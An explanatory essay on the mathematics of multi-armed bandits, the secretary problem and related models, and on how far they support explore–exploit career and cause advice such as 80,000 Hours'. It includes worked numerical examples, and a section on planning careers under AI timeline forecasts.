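# Limits of the explore–exploit heuristic for careers and causes

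## What do the bandit results prove, and how did they become career advice?

The explore–exploit heuristic is a rule of thumb for choices that people face repeatedly over a long period: try many options early, then settle on the best. Advisers apply it to careers and to causes, the social problems to which someone might give money or years of work. A prominent version is *Career exploration*, an article by 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want careers with social impact. The rule owes much of its authority to some unusually strong results that mathematicians have proved about the multi-armed bandit problem. Those results depend on conditions, some of which a career meets much better than others.

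In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the one picked. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the name to "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, called arms, whose average payoffs differ and are unknown, and must decide where each coin goes. William Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must choose one of several treatments for a disease to give the next patient.

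Each play gives the gambler a payoff and some information about the arm. Exploiting means choosing the arm that looks best now, and exploring means choosing an arm partly to learn about it. A gambler who only exploits may spend the evening on the second-best arm because the best one happened to lose on its first play, while one who only explores never uses what they learn to win more.

### The Gittins–Jones theorem

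For decades the bandit problem was widely considered hopeless. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) retells an exchange in which a well-known scholar, asked how he would react to news of a solution, answers that the problem is not the sort that can have one. In *Brian Christian on computer science algorithms that tackle fundamental and universal problems* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Christian, a co-author of *Algorithms to Live By*, says the solution came out of a consulting job. In the 1970s John Gittins was advising Unilever on how to split its budget between developing new drugs and marketing existing ones. A company expects to go on indefinitely but prefers money now to money later, so Gittins assumed an endless run of payoffs, each worth a fixed fraction of the one before. He scored each arm separately against a guaranteed payoff, hoping for a decent approximation, and found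 that this gave the exact answer.

*Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) sets out what the theorem of Gittins and Jones (1974) requires. The arms are independent, so playing one gives no evidence about another. An arm's state changes only when the player plays it. The player discounts geometrically, so with a discount factor of 0.9, next year's payoff has 0.9 of the weight of this year's, and the following year's has 0.81. The horizon, the time left in which the player can use what they have learned, is infinite. Switching between arms is free. The player must also start with definite probabilities for how each arm might turn out, a requirement that is easy to overlook because textbook problems supply them.

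Under these conditions, every arm has a Gittins index, which is the guaranteed payoff per period that would make someone indifferent between taking that payoff and playing the arm with the option of switching to the payoff later. A strategy is optimal if and only if it always plays an arm with the highest index. An arm's index depends only on that arm and the discount factor, so a person with thirty possible careers could score them one at a time.

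The theorem applies more widely than people tend to assume, because an arm can change while someone plays it. Only the idle arms have to stay the same. Christian gives playing the violin as a case that fits the bandit picture badly, because the payoff grows with practice. That is a fair objection to simple slot machines, but the theorem allows for such growth.

The theorem's other conditions are strict. Banks and Sundaram cite Berry and Fristedt's earlier proof that geometric discounting is necessary, and they proved that no index rule is optimal in general once switching has a cost. Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile", but they also describe problems in which playing the highest index still works very well even though it is no longer optimal. When a condition fails, the proof no longer applies, but how much of the advice still holds has to be judged case by case.

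### A sure job against a long shot

In a simple example, someone is choosing between two jobs, whose value could be measured in money, satisfaction or good done. The safe job yields 0.5 a year. The risky job has a 20% chance of yielding 1 every year and an 80% chance of yielding 0, and working in it for a year reveals which. The annual discount factor is 0.9.

A payoff of 1 every year for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the sure job is worth 5. For someone who could never leave it, the long shot would be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is dreadful. But a bad first year costs only that year if the sure job is still there, and with free return the trial is worth

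0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = 5.6.

The gain over staying put is 0.6, which is the 0.9 expected from later years minus the 0.3 lost in the first. The first year of the trial pays 0.2 on average, where the sure job would have paid 0.5. The trial also gives a 20% chance of earning an extra 0.5 in every year from the second onwards. Those extra earnings would be worth 4.5 today, so a 20% chance of them is worth 0.9.

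If the sure job pays *s*, staying is worth 10*s* and trying the long shot is worth 2 + 7.2*s*. The two are equal at *s* = 0.2/(1 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.71, which is the long shot's Gittins index. Trying the long shot is better whenever the sure job pays less than this.

A third job shows how far the index can differ from the average. Suppose a middling job has an even chance of paying 0.6 or 0.4 a year, and you again learn which after one year. Its average is 0.5, far above the long shot's 0.2, yet its index is only about 0.58, lower than the long shot's. With all three jobs open, the best plan is to start with the long shot, fall back on the middling job, and keep the sure job for last. This plan is worth about 5.92, against 5.86 for starting with the middling job. The difference is small, but comparing the two jobs' averages would suggest the opposite order.

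The optimal policy in the two-job case gives the best average result, but four in five people who follow it end up with 4.5, less than the 5 they would have had by never trying the other job.

### Regret

Gittins's method needs probabilities in advance. A separate line of research developed methods that work without them but offer a weaker guarantee. This research measures performance by regret, the payoff lost compared with always playing the best arm. If the best arm averages 0.7 and someone plays one that averages 0.5, each play adds 0.2 to the regret.

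Some regret is unavoidable, since the player has to find out which arm is best. Expected regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials, and good algorithms keep it to that rate. This growth is slow, since going from 100 trials to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a memorial paper for the statistician Tze Leung Lai, credits Lai and Robbins (1985) with the first lower bound of this kind and with a strategy that attains it in the long run.

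The strategy is called the upper confidence bound. The player estimates how high each arm's average payoff could plausibly be, then plays the arm with the highest estimate. In the version Christian describes, this estimate is the arm's average so far plus √(2 ln *n* / *m*), where *n* is the total number of plays and *m* is the number of plays of that arm. The added term is large for an arm that has rarely been played and shrinks as that arm is played more. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty.

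Exploring for a fixed period and then committing for good does worse. As Christian points out, there is some fixed chance that the exploration picked the wrong arm, in which case every later play adds to the loss, so expected regret grows linearly with the number of trials. Taken strictly, the regret results therefore support never fully settling, unlike the popular version of the heuristic.

The logarithm also describes only average regret, which can hide rare, very large losses. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that for algorithms tuned to reach the Lai–Robbins bound, the chance of a regret larger than *x* falls only about as fast as 1/*x*. The most likely cause of such a loss is that the best arm gives poor rewards on its first few plays and the algorithm rarely tries it again. The career equivalent would be dropping the right field after one bad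 internship. Doubling the amount of exploration makes the chance of a large loss fall roughly as 1/*x*². Fan and Glynn also find that expected regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of trials when the best arm's rewards vary more than the algorithm's designer assumed.

A career also allows few trials. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested in the interview that it holds ten or twenty pulls of the lever, at one to three years each. With twenty plays, two arms and payoffs between 0 and 1, the formula above gives an arm tried once a bonus of about 2.4. That is more than the whole range of possible payoffs, so the player would have to go back to that arm however badly it had done. At this scale the formula is useless as a guide to when to stop, though careers advice can borrow the attitude behind it.

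### From the casino to the careers guide

The careers guide at the time encouraged uncertain people to try several things over a few years. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Todd said that reading about upper confidence bounds had made him wonder whether that was right, or whether people should go straight to the option that could plausibly be best and switch later if it failed. The article now usually recommends starting with that option, and compares this approach to the upper-confidence rule.

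80,000 Hours calls these "upside options". It advises readers to rank long-term paths by how well they would go in, say, the best 10% of scenarios, try one of the most promising, and move to the next if it isn't going well. Someone at the very start of their career might consider the best 5% of scenarios, and later the best 20%. 80,000 Hours adds that a path is worth testing only if it might be much better than the person's current best guess, they are unsure about it, and a trial would resolve that uncertainty fairly easily.

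Against a sure job paying 0.5, ranking by upside and the Gittins index both pick the long shot. They can disagree because ranking by upside ignores how good the fallback is. If the sure job paid 0.8, the long shot would still have the better upside, 1 against 0.8, but its index of 0.71 would be too low, and trying it would lose about 0.24 on average.

The article's other strategy is to plan several trials in a careful order and decide afterwards. For example, someone might do internships during college, then do something unusual for a year or two, then go to graduate school, which puts them back on a standard track. 80,000 Hours thinks it reasonable for people focused on impact to make exploration a top priority for 5–20% of their career, or two to eight years.

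Christian illustrates the case for exploring early with a year in Spain. The second restaurant a visitor tries has a 50% chance of being the best so far, the tenth has a 10% chance, and a wonderful find in the last week can be enjoyed for only one or two dinners. Delay also shrinks the gain in the running example, from 0.6 now to about 0.21 for someone who waits ten years, but for a different reason. The horizon in that example is endless, so the long shot's index is 0.71 at both twenty-five and sixty. The intuition that the young should explore because they have longer to benefit comes from problems with an end date, which the Gittins–Jones theorem doesn't cover.

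### The 37% rule

The secretary problem, a different piece of mathematics, gives an exact figure for how long to look. An employer wants to hire the single best of a known number of applicants and interviews them one at a time, in random order. After each interview, the employer can only rank that applicant against those already seen, and must immediately hire or permanently reject them. The optimal rule is to reject roughly the first 37% (1/*e*), then hire the first applicant who is better than all of them. This rule finds the best applicant about 37% of the time, even when there are a million.

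80,000 Hours explains in a footnote why it doesn't adopt the figure. The problem assumes that there is no penalty for searching and that the second-best outcome is worth no more than the worst. Correcting those assumptions shortens the search considerably. Letting people return to an earlier option lengthens it (Christian's figure is 61% if a rejected candidate would accept a belated offer half the time), but probably not by enough to offset the other corrections. People also know a good deal about jobs before trying them, which can justify committing early to something great. Growing productivity means people give up less by exploring early, while discounting future impact shortens the useful time horizon; 80,000 Hours thinks the net effect is again less exploration. The 5–20% range is therefore a judgement based on the direction of several corrections rather than the result of a theorem.

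The two borrowed models also contradict each other on whether one can return to an earlier option, which matters a great deal in careers. One always can in the basic bandit problem but never in the secretary problem.

### What the advocates already concede

Advocates of the heuristic already acknowledge that jobs are not slot machines. 80,000 Hours limits the case for long shots to people whose downside is capped, with a backup plan and the means to switch. It acknowledges that many people are not in a position to explore at all. It warns about "elevator" careers such as academia, which are hard to re-enter after leaving, and about fragile fields, where a clumsy newcomer can make things worse. It also counts delay as a drawback when a problem is urgent, even while arguing that a ten-year search could be worth the time.

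In the interview, Christian also notes that the standard problem has instant feedback, fixed payoffs and bounded losses, and that someone who tries a job and then returns to the old one faces the drawbacks of switching twice. He says the player should start looking at the lower end of the confidence interval if a machine might explode. Robert Wiblin, the host, adds that sampling widely works badly in winner-takes-all fields such as music. Most of these concessions suggest exploring a little less or a little more, without specifying an amount.

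The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to the slot-machine metaphor in *Don't call it a bandit* because looking for the best machine makes sense only if one has to play or if some machine has a positive expected payoff. Real slot machines all lose money for the player, so the best strategy is to stay out of the casino. A bandit model can include abstention as another arm with a payoff of zero, but whoever uses the model has to remember to add it. This matters more for causes than for jobs, since most people need some job but nobody has to launch a particular project.

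The step from bandits to careers and causes rests on these assumptions:

- Switching is free, and an option left behind is still there later.
- The time left is endless, and each year counts for a fixed fraction of the year before.
- An option does not change while nobody is using it.
- Trying one option gives no evidence about the others.
- A trial is quick and its result is clear.
- A few trials are enough to judge an option's average payoff, and the average is what matters.
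- Losses are bounded, and at least one option is worth taking.

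## What changes when switching is costly, doors close and the time left is unknown?

Most people who change jobs lose something, such as seniority, a few months' income or colleagues who know their work. In the running example, suppose each move costs *c*, in the same units as a year's pay. Leaving the sure job costs *c* at once. The long shot fails four times in five, and the person then pays *c* again a year later to go back, which adds 0.8 × 0.9 × *c* = 0.72*c* on average. The value of the trial falls from 5.6 to 5.6 − 1.72*c*. Once *c* passes about 0.35, or 70% of a year's sure pay, the trial is worth less than the 5 from staying put.

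A student swapping one internship for another pays far less than that, while someone who has to move a family and sell a house could easily pay more. Since switching tends to get more expensive with age, there is a reason to explore while young regardless of how many years remain.

### A bonus for the option in use

Banks and Sundaram prove that once switching has a cost, no method of scoring each job separately is always optimal, even if every move costs the same. This is because the value of leaving a job depends on whether one might come back. The cost of returning to the sure job matters to someone who leaves it for the long shot, since they will probably return, but not to someone who leaves it for another job that certainly pays 0.7, since they never will. A single score for the sure job would have to include that cost in the first comparison and leave it out in the second.

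At a minimum, the score has to depend on whether the person is already in the job. If two jobs are otherwise identical, the current one is better because staying avoids the cost of switching. When *c* = 0.35, a person in the sure job should try the long shot only if the sure job pays less than about 0.50. Someone who has just started the long shot and doesn't yet know how it will turn out should leave only for a sure job paying more than about 0.75. If the sure job pays 0.6, both should stay where they are, although they face the same two jobs and hold the same beliefs. This policy is optimal, even though it looks like inertia from outside.

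The impossibility result is less damaging than it sounds. In the numerical example that completes the proof, the candidate index ranks the wrong arm higher, by 0.302 to 0.300, and following it would lose about 2% of the achievable value. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* tests Asawa and Teneketzis's fix, which gives each project one score for continuing it and another for switching to it. In randomly generated problems with two or three projects, this policy came close to the optimum and did substantially better than the plain Gittins index.

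The kind of cost matters too. Banks and Sundaram cite Martin Weitzman's earlier result that an optimal index does exist when a person pays only the first time they use an option. Getting a professional licence is roughly like this. If the long shot had an entry fee but returning were free, the trial would be worthwhile for fees up to 0.6.

### When the door closes

Some moves cannot be reversed. Let *r* be the chance that the sure job takes the person back after a failed trial, and suppose they are otherwise left with nothing. The trial is then worth 2 + 3.6*r*, which exceeds 5 only if *r* is above 83%. Academia is the usual example of a track that is hard to re-enter. An academic in this position would need more than a five-in-six chance of getting a comparable post again, and few could count on that.

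But "nothing" is a pessimistic assumption, since an academic whose start-up fails can usually find other work. If that work is worth 0.3 a year to them, the chance of returning to academia needed to justify the trial drops to 58%. If it is worth more than about 0.42, the trial is worthwhile even if they can never return. Someone on such a track should therefore carefully consider their third option, which people weighing two jobs tend to ignore.

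The person's starting point also matters. Someone who has taken neither job can try the long shot first and the sure job second, and get the full 5.6 without going back to a job they left, as long as the sure job is still open to newcomers a year later. An undergraduate who works in industry for a year before applying to graduate school is in that position, but a junior professor who leaves for a year may not be.

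*Irrevocable Multi-Armed Bandit Policies* (Farias and Madan, 2018) also examines how much a player loses by never returning to a dropped arm. Farias and Madan had in mind clothing retailers, who don't want to keep withdrawing and reintroducing products. Under their policy, the player ranks the arms once, at the outset, by expected reward relative to the expected time spent earning it, then works down the list. For a broad class of bandits, this earns at least an eighth of what the best unrestricted policy would earn. In simulations the loss was at most about 5–10%, measured against an upper bound on the best possible result.

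Guha and Munagala, in *Multi-armed Bandits with Metric Switching Costs*, prove something similar for problems where switching is costly. In one example, a worker tries out several firms during a trial period and must then settle at one. The worker can fix the order of the firms in advance, visit each at most once, and still expect at least roughly a quarter of what the best fully flexible plan would give.

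Worst-case guarantees like these offer little practical reassurance, because an eighth of 5.6 is 0.7, while staying in the sure job gives 5. The simulations are more encouraging, and the running example is consistent with them. Being unable to return does limited damage to someone who knows about it beforehand, since they will stay in the sure job and get 5, which is 89% of 5.6. Someone who leaves expecting to return freely and then can't does worse, because a trial with no way back is worth only 2.

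Neither guarantee covers lasting harm. Farias and Madan assume that rewards are never negative. Guha and Munagala cap total switching costs but do not subtract them from the reward. Real failures can leave people with debts, poor health or a damaged reputation. In the running example, the whole gain disappears if a failed trial lowers the person's pay in every later year by more than about 0.083, a sixth of the sure pay.

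### Learning by waiting

All of this assumes that people learn about an option only by trying it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a case where information arrives with time whether or not anyone acts. A developer can build on a wild area now or later but can never restore it. Building now gives up the chance to use later information about the consequences, and Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann work through a two-period version. Building at once is right only if the first period's benefit exceeds the probability that building turns out to be a mistake, multiplied by the loss if it does. Irreversible actions can pass this test, but a planner who ignores the prospect of learning will approve too many of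 them.

Suppose the person in the running example could learn how the long shot would turn out by spending another year in the sure job. They would then move only on good news, and waiting would be worth

0.5 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5) = 5.9.

This beats the 5.6 from trying at once, even though returning is free. Waiting is better as long as the chance of learning the answer during the year is above one in six.

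The choice between trying and waiting therefore depends on what the person is unsure about. They can learn by waiting whether a new field attracts funding or a friend's start-up survives, but they have to try the work to find out whether they are any good at it or can stand it. In Fisher and Hanemann's version of this distinction, a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, whereas biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone felling it. The case for some trying is stronger when there is no other way to get the information.

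How much one must do to learn varies a great deal. An oil company can drill exploratory wells before developing a whole field, and a month's unpaid leave may teach as much about a job as resigning to take it. Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, find that adding the possibility of learning by developing can lead a planner to preserve more land, probably because a planner who would otherwise have developed everything now develops a part and looks at the result. Someone considering a new job could likewise try it part-time instead of resigning.

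### Payoffs that grow with practice

Farias and Madan's guarantee also requires decreasing returns, meaning that each further play of an arm adds, on average, no more than the play before. Surgery and novel-writing don't meet this condition, because they yield little for years and may then yield a lot. A person who tries each for a year will see almost no return from either.

*A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2026) models this as a choice between two arms over a fixed time *T*. The stable arm always yields a reward of 1. The striving arm yields nothing until the person has put in an unknown amount of practice, after which its reward rises steadily at rate α. The person doesn't know the odds and wants to guarantee the largest possible fraction of the reward they could have had with hindsight. Alternating between the arms doesn't help, since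 doing all the striving first reveals the reward sooner. The best plan is to strive until √(2*T*/α) years remain and then switch to the stable arm for good.

With a forty-year career and α = 0.2, that means striving for twenty years before giving up. This guarantees the person at least half of what they could have earned with hindsight. Twenty years seems far too long, and this is largely a result of the criterion, which gives the same weight to a payoff that arrives just after the person quits as to one that never arrives. Someone who assigned probabilities and thought success unlikely would stop much sooner.

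The comparisons between people are more useful than the stopping time. Someone who expects a steeper rise holds out longer, which helps if the payoff arrives in the extra years. If it never arrives, they have fewer years left in the stable job. Blum and colleagues then add a cost of striving and rule out debt, so a person with no savings must spend half their time in the stable job to pay for the other half. That person gives up on the same date as someone whose benefactor covers the cost, but has had only half as much practice. Telling the poorer person to persevere lengthens the gamble and leaves them with less if it fails. Giving them money would double the time they can spend striving without reducing what they earn in the stable job afterwards.

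### Choices that change the chooser

Practice changes a job's payoff, but a job can also change what a person wants. That is harder for a bandit model to handle because the model requires one fixed scale of payoffs. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way and radically change their point of view. Villiger, who surveys the debate, describes this as a challenge to standard theories of rational choice. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Entering a religious order would be another, and some careers may come close.

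Suppose the long shot fails, and a year of it has left the person bored by their old job, which they now value at 0.4 a year instead of 0.5. The trial was worth 5.6 by their old values, so they were right to make it, but 4.88 by their new ones, which is less than the 5 they had before. The Gittins–Jones theorem gives no rule for choosing which set of values to use.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised the problem before Paul did, in her essay *Big Decisions*, first published in 2006. She suggests that decision theory applies only to ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. On this view, the theory would easily cover the choice of a summer internship but might not cover the choice of a vocation.

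One reply is that people can choose by what they believe to be objectively worthwhile, without predicting how a life will feel from the inside. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) explains, a person can still compare expected values if such beliefs are enough to go on. The reply works better for causes than for careers, because someone choosing between malaria and animal welfare is mainly concerned with what happens to others. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, confine the difficulty of prediction to cases where the chooser's own experience is part of the outcome. They also raise a second difficulty, which applies to causes as well, about choices that will foreseeably change the chooser's preferences. For example, five years in an animal welfare organisation may change how much weight someone gives to animals.

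### How long is long enough?

So far the running example has had an endless future, discounted by a factor of 0.9 a year. Suppose instead that exactly *N* years remain, with no discounting. The sure job gives 0.5*N* in total. The trial gives 0.2*N* + 0.8 × 0.5 × (*N* − 1), which is 0.1*N* − 0.4 more than the sure job, so it breaks even when four years remain.

A person who doesn't know *N* can put the expected number of years into the same formula, because each extra year raises the gain by the same amount. Suppose there is a 60% chance that two years remain and a 40% chance that thirty do. The expected number is 13.2 years, and the trial gains 0.92 on average. Someone who planned around two years, which is both the median and the most likely outcome, would calculate a loss of 0.2 and wrongly stay put.

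The original example also fits this formula. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance, at the end of each year, that everything stops. The expected horizon is then ten years, and the formula gives the same gain of 0.6 as before. Because the risk is constant, the expected time left is still ten years however long the person has already lasted, which is why age made no difference to the index.

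Few real horizons are like that. In the two-or-thirty case, a person who waits two years will know whether they have another twenty-eight. Waiting until then to start the trial gains 0.96 on average, slightly more than starting now. The mean is enough to decide whether a trial now is better than no trial, but not whether to start now or later.

### Careers before transformative AI

In 2026 many people were asking this question about their own careers, because they thought AI might soon make their plans obsolete. Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, argues for planning with a wide range of dates. He forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and be able to take over the world if its goals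 were wrong. His median is 2038, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from three years away to a hundred.

The calculations here assume that whatever a person learns from a trial becomes useless when such AI arrives. If that were certain to happen in two or three years, the trial would not be worthwhile. On Ord's forecast the trial is worthwhile, because half the probability lies beyond twelve years, which alone puts the expected horizon above six. Ord also quotes a shorter forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI that matches top human experts at almost everything. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, right at the break-even point, but he gives a 10% chance of a date after 2050. For someone with at least twenty-five working years left, that 10% is enough to raise the mean above four years.

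These sums treat every year's work as equally valuable, but Ord argues that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so an hour of it does more good today. If this year's work is worth twice as much as a later year's, a year spent on the trial loses twice as much, and the trial is worthwhile only if the expected time left is at least seven years. Ord's forecast still leaves that much time for someone with a full career ahead, but Kokotajlo's may not.

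Much of the debate is about a different choice, between starting work now and building skills first. One university student compared sprinting into AI safety research with staying in school to build foundations. The student guessed that the sprint would achieve 5 units of impact if AI came soon and 2 if it came later, while staying in school would achieve 0 if AI came soon and 50 if it came later. On these numbers, the sprint is better only for someone more than about 91% confident that AI will come soon. The student says the figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 50. Replacing it with 10 lowers the threshold to about 62%.

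That calculation compares sprinting with investing, not exploiting with exploring. The student who stays in school isn't testing options, but has chosen a path that pays off late. A short horizon counts against both exploring and investing, but more strongly against long investments. In the running example, a one-year trial takes four years to break even, while a six-year doctorate has produced little by then. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* accordingly advises against long training periods, but a reader can follow that advice and still try several things for a few months each.

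Slow projects can keep much of their value even when the time left is quite uncertain. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. Ord also guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

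The right plan also depends on what a person could achieve in the next few years. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd sets out scenarios ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior government official may have a great deal of influence now and would give it up by spending a year trying something else, whereas a new graduate would give up much less.

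## What can a trial teach when payoffs change, options are related and a few outcomes dominate?

A trial's result is useful only while it stays true. In the running example, a successful long shot yields 1 a year for ever. Suppose instead that each year the yield has some chance of dropping permanently to 0.5, perhaps because other people crowd into the field. The trial still gives up 0.3 in its first year, but the later gain shrinks, and the trial stops being worthwhile once the yearly chance of a drop exceeds one in six. At that rate, the higher yield lasts about six years on average.

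Change can also improve an option that someone has already rejected. Suppose a failed long shot has a 2% chance each year of becoming good and staying good. Trying it again after five years back in the sure job is then better than never trying it again. Change gives people a reason to recheck old findings, but it also means that new findings go out of date sooner.

### Restless bandits

Jobs that change while nobody is doing them violate the Gittins–Jones condition that idle arms stay the same. The mathematician Peter Whittle dropped that condition in the 1980s. *On an index policy for restless bandits* (Weber and Weiss, 1990) describes a restless project as one whose state changes whether or not anyone works on it.

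Restless problems are much harder to solve. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, reports a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that finding the exact optimum is intractable in general, even if every change is perfectly predictable. The proof concerns methods that must work for any number of arms with any pattern of change. Small cases, such as the one-in-six threshold above, can still be solved by hand.

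Whittle proposed giving each project an approximate score, equal to the payment for leaving it idle that would make someone indifferent between doing so and working on it. If idle projects don't change, this score is the Gittins index. Whittle conjectured that following the score becomes nearly optimal when there are very many projects and a fixed fraction of them can receive attention at once. That might suit a foundation with hundreds of grants, but a person who can do only one job at a time doesn't have many active projects to average over.

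*Chasing a Moving Target* (Posen and Levinthal, 2012) tested the common advice that organisations should explore more when the world changes faster. Its simulated organisations chose among ten options over 500 periods, and occasional shocks reset about half of the payoffs. As shocks became more frequent, the best amount of exploration rose at first, then fell once the chance of a shock passed roughly 1–2% per period. Beyond that point, new knowledge didn't stay useful long enough to justify the exploration needed to gain it.

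*Pack Light on the Move* (LiCalzi and Marchiori, 2014) argues that the initial rise comes from a flaw in how the simulated organisations learned. They averaged all their past results, including those from before a shock, so they needed extra exploration to outweigh stale evidence. When they could discard old results, the best amount of exploration fell as shocks became more frequent, with no initial rise. Performance improved most when the organisations also reset long-neglected options to a neutral rating. Someone who dismissed a field ten years ago could likewise treat it as an open question.

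Both simulations run for far more periods than a career has, so their percentages don't apply to careers. But in both, frequent change is a reason to explore less, though people often treat it as a reason to explore more.

Some findings also last longer than others. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, call this the durability of information. In their example, a player chooses between two coins and wins a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but after each toss there is a 99% chance that a fresh coin replaces it. One toss shows which kind of coin the second one is, but that knowledge is almost useless for the next toss.

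The best plan, never tossing the second coin, earns 99 cents a toss. Thompson sampling, a popular method that draws a plausible value for each option and plays the highest, picks the second coin almost half the time and earns at most 75 cents. Liu and colleagues' alternative gives low priority to information that will soon be out of date, and beat Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated. Someone choosing what to test will probably find that learning whether they enjoy teaching stays useful for longer than learning whether a particular kind of start-up can raise money this year.

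### Learning about one path from another

The basic theorem also assumes that trying one arm gives no evidence about the others. Suppose someone has five long shots, each with a 20% chance of paying 1 a year, and the sure job at 0.5 as a fallback. If the five are independent, trying them in turn is worth about 6.73. If they all succeed or fail together, one failure rules out the rest, and the five are worth only 5.6, the same as a single long shot. If exactly one of them is good, each failure raises the chances of those remaining, and trying them in turn is worth 8.19.

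In this last case, a year-long test that identifies the good path may be better than trying any of the paths. The test is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, but its Gittins index is zero because it produces no payoff itself, so someone who scored each option separately would rank it last.

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) shows that other standard methods make the same mistake. In one example, a single action out of many pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An extra action always pays a mediocre amount that depends on which action is the good one, so taking it once reveals the answer. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds never take it, because they choose only actions that might be the best. They test the others one by one, so their expected regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

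Russo and Van Roy's own method balances an action's expected loss against how much it would reveal about which option is best. It picks the action that minimises the square of the expected loss, divided by the information gained. It takes the revealing action immediately, and its regret doesn't depend on how many other actions there are.

Ranking careers by their upside, as 80,000 Hours advises, undervalues small tests. A conversation with someone in the field or a two-week project has no upside as a career, but either may settle which career to try. 80,000 Hours recognises this elsewhere, in its example of Jess, a maths and philosophy graduate. She spent several months in finance and ruled it out, tried some non-profit work, and talked to many people in academia. Those conversations led to an offer of a PhD place in psychology.

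Short tests can also be worth doing even if they are quite unreliable. In the five-path example, suppose the test sometimes leads the person to the wrong path, and they discover this after a year on it and then try the other four in turn. A year-long test has to be right about 60% of the time to beat starting immediately, but a three-month test has to be right only about 30% of the time. A blind guess would be right 20% of the time.

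Some jobs let people test several paths at once. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, the player can test half of the remaining candidates together each turn and learn whether the good one is among them. With sixteen candidates, this finds it in four turns, while testing them one at a time could take sixteen. A person can't try eight careers in a year, but 80,000 Hours suggests small companies, consulting and some kinds of freelancing as ways to try several skills or industries in one job.

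80,000 Hours often advises people who are very uncertain about their careers and are tempted by accounting or consulting, even though they are fairly sure they don't want to stay there. Such a job may build useful skills, but it teaches them little about where to go next if they would leave regardless of what they learned there.

Other people's experience is the easiest evidence to get, but it is biased because the people available to talk about a field are mostly those who stayed in it. Someone considering the field should also look for people who left.

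### When a few outcomes dominate

In some fields a few large successes account for most of the total value. If each project has a 2% chance of producing 100 units of value and otherwise produces nothing, the average is 2 units, yet 82% of people who complete ten projects will see no success. Someone who compared ten such projects with ten in a field that reliably produces 1 unit per project would probably conclude that the reliable field is better, even though its average is half as high.

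Ten failures are weak evidence that a field is worthless. Suppose someone starts with even odds that either one project in fifty succeeds or none do. After ten failures, they should still give the first possibility a 45% chance. Even if it is true, they would need about 150 projects, far more than a career allows, to have a 95% chance of at least one success. But a hundred people doing ten projects each would produce about twenty successes between them, so a whole field's track record can be much more informative than one person's results.

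Comparing averages still makes sense if the total matters. In the extreme-bandit problem, only the single best result counts, as it might for a scientist who hopes for one great discovery, and the best option can depend on how many tries remain. Suppose one kind of project has a 50% chance of yielding 10 and another has a 2% chance of yielding 100. The first kind gives a higher expected best result for someone with up to five projects left, while the second does for someone with six or more.

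Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2016), in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, prove that learning is much harder when only the best outcome counts. For any policy, there are sets of K options on which it needs about K times as many tries to do as well as always choosing the best single option. With five options, it needs about five times as many, which is no better than dividing the tries equally. The proof uses options whose ranking keeps changing as the number of tries grows, so early results never show which option will be best later.

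Nishihara and colleagues caution that this is a worst case and doesn't mean that nothing works in practice. They also show that trying a mixture can be better than committing to one arm. If a safe project always scores 0.5, and a risky one has a 25% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, the expected best score from two tries is 0.5 with two safe projects, about 0.44 with two risky ones, and 0.625 with one of each.

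Learning works again under stronger assumptions. In *Max K-armed bandit*, Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017) assume that large payoffs follow something close to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a payoff above *x* falls roughly as a fixed power of *x* when *x* is large. The frequency of moderately large payoffs then helps a player estimate how likely the very largest ones are. Over a long enough run, the best arm is the one whose chance of a huge payoff falls most slowly as payoff size increases. A player can find it by trying every arm a set number of times, and then commit to it.

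In careers, it is sometimes plausible that moderate successes help predict very large ones. A researcher whose papers are often quite influential may be more likely to write a hugely influential one. This assumption fails where success is all or nothing, as with a campaign for a single law, because there are no moderate successes to learn from.

### Is a ten-year search worth it?

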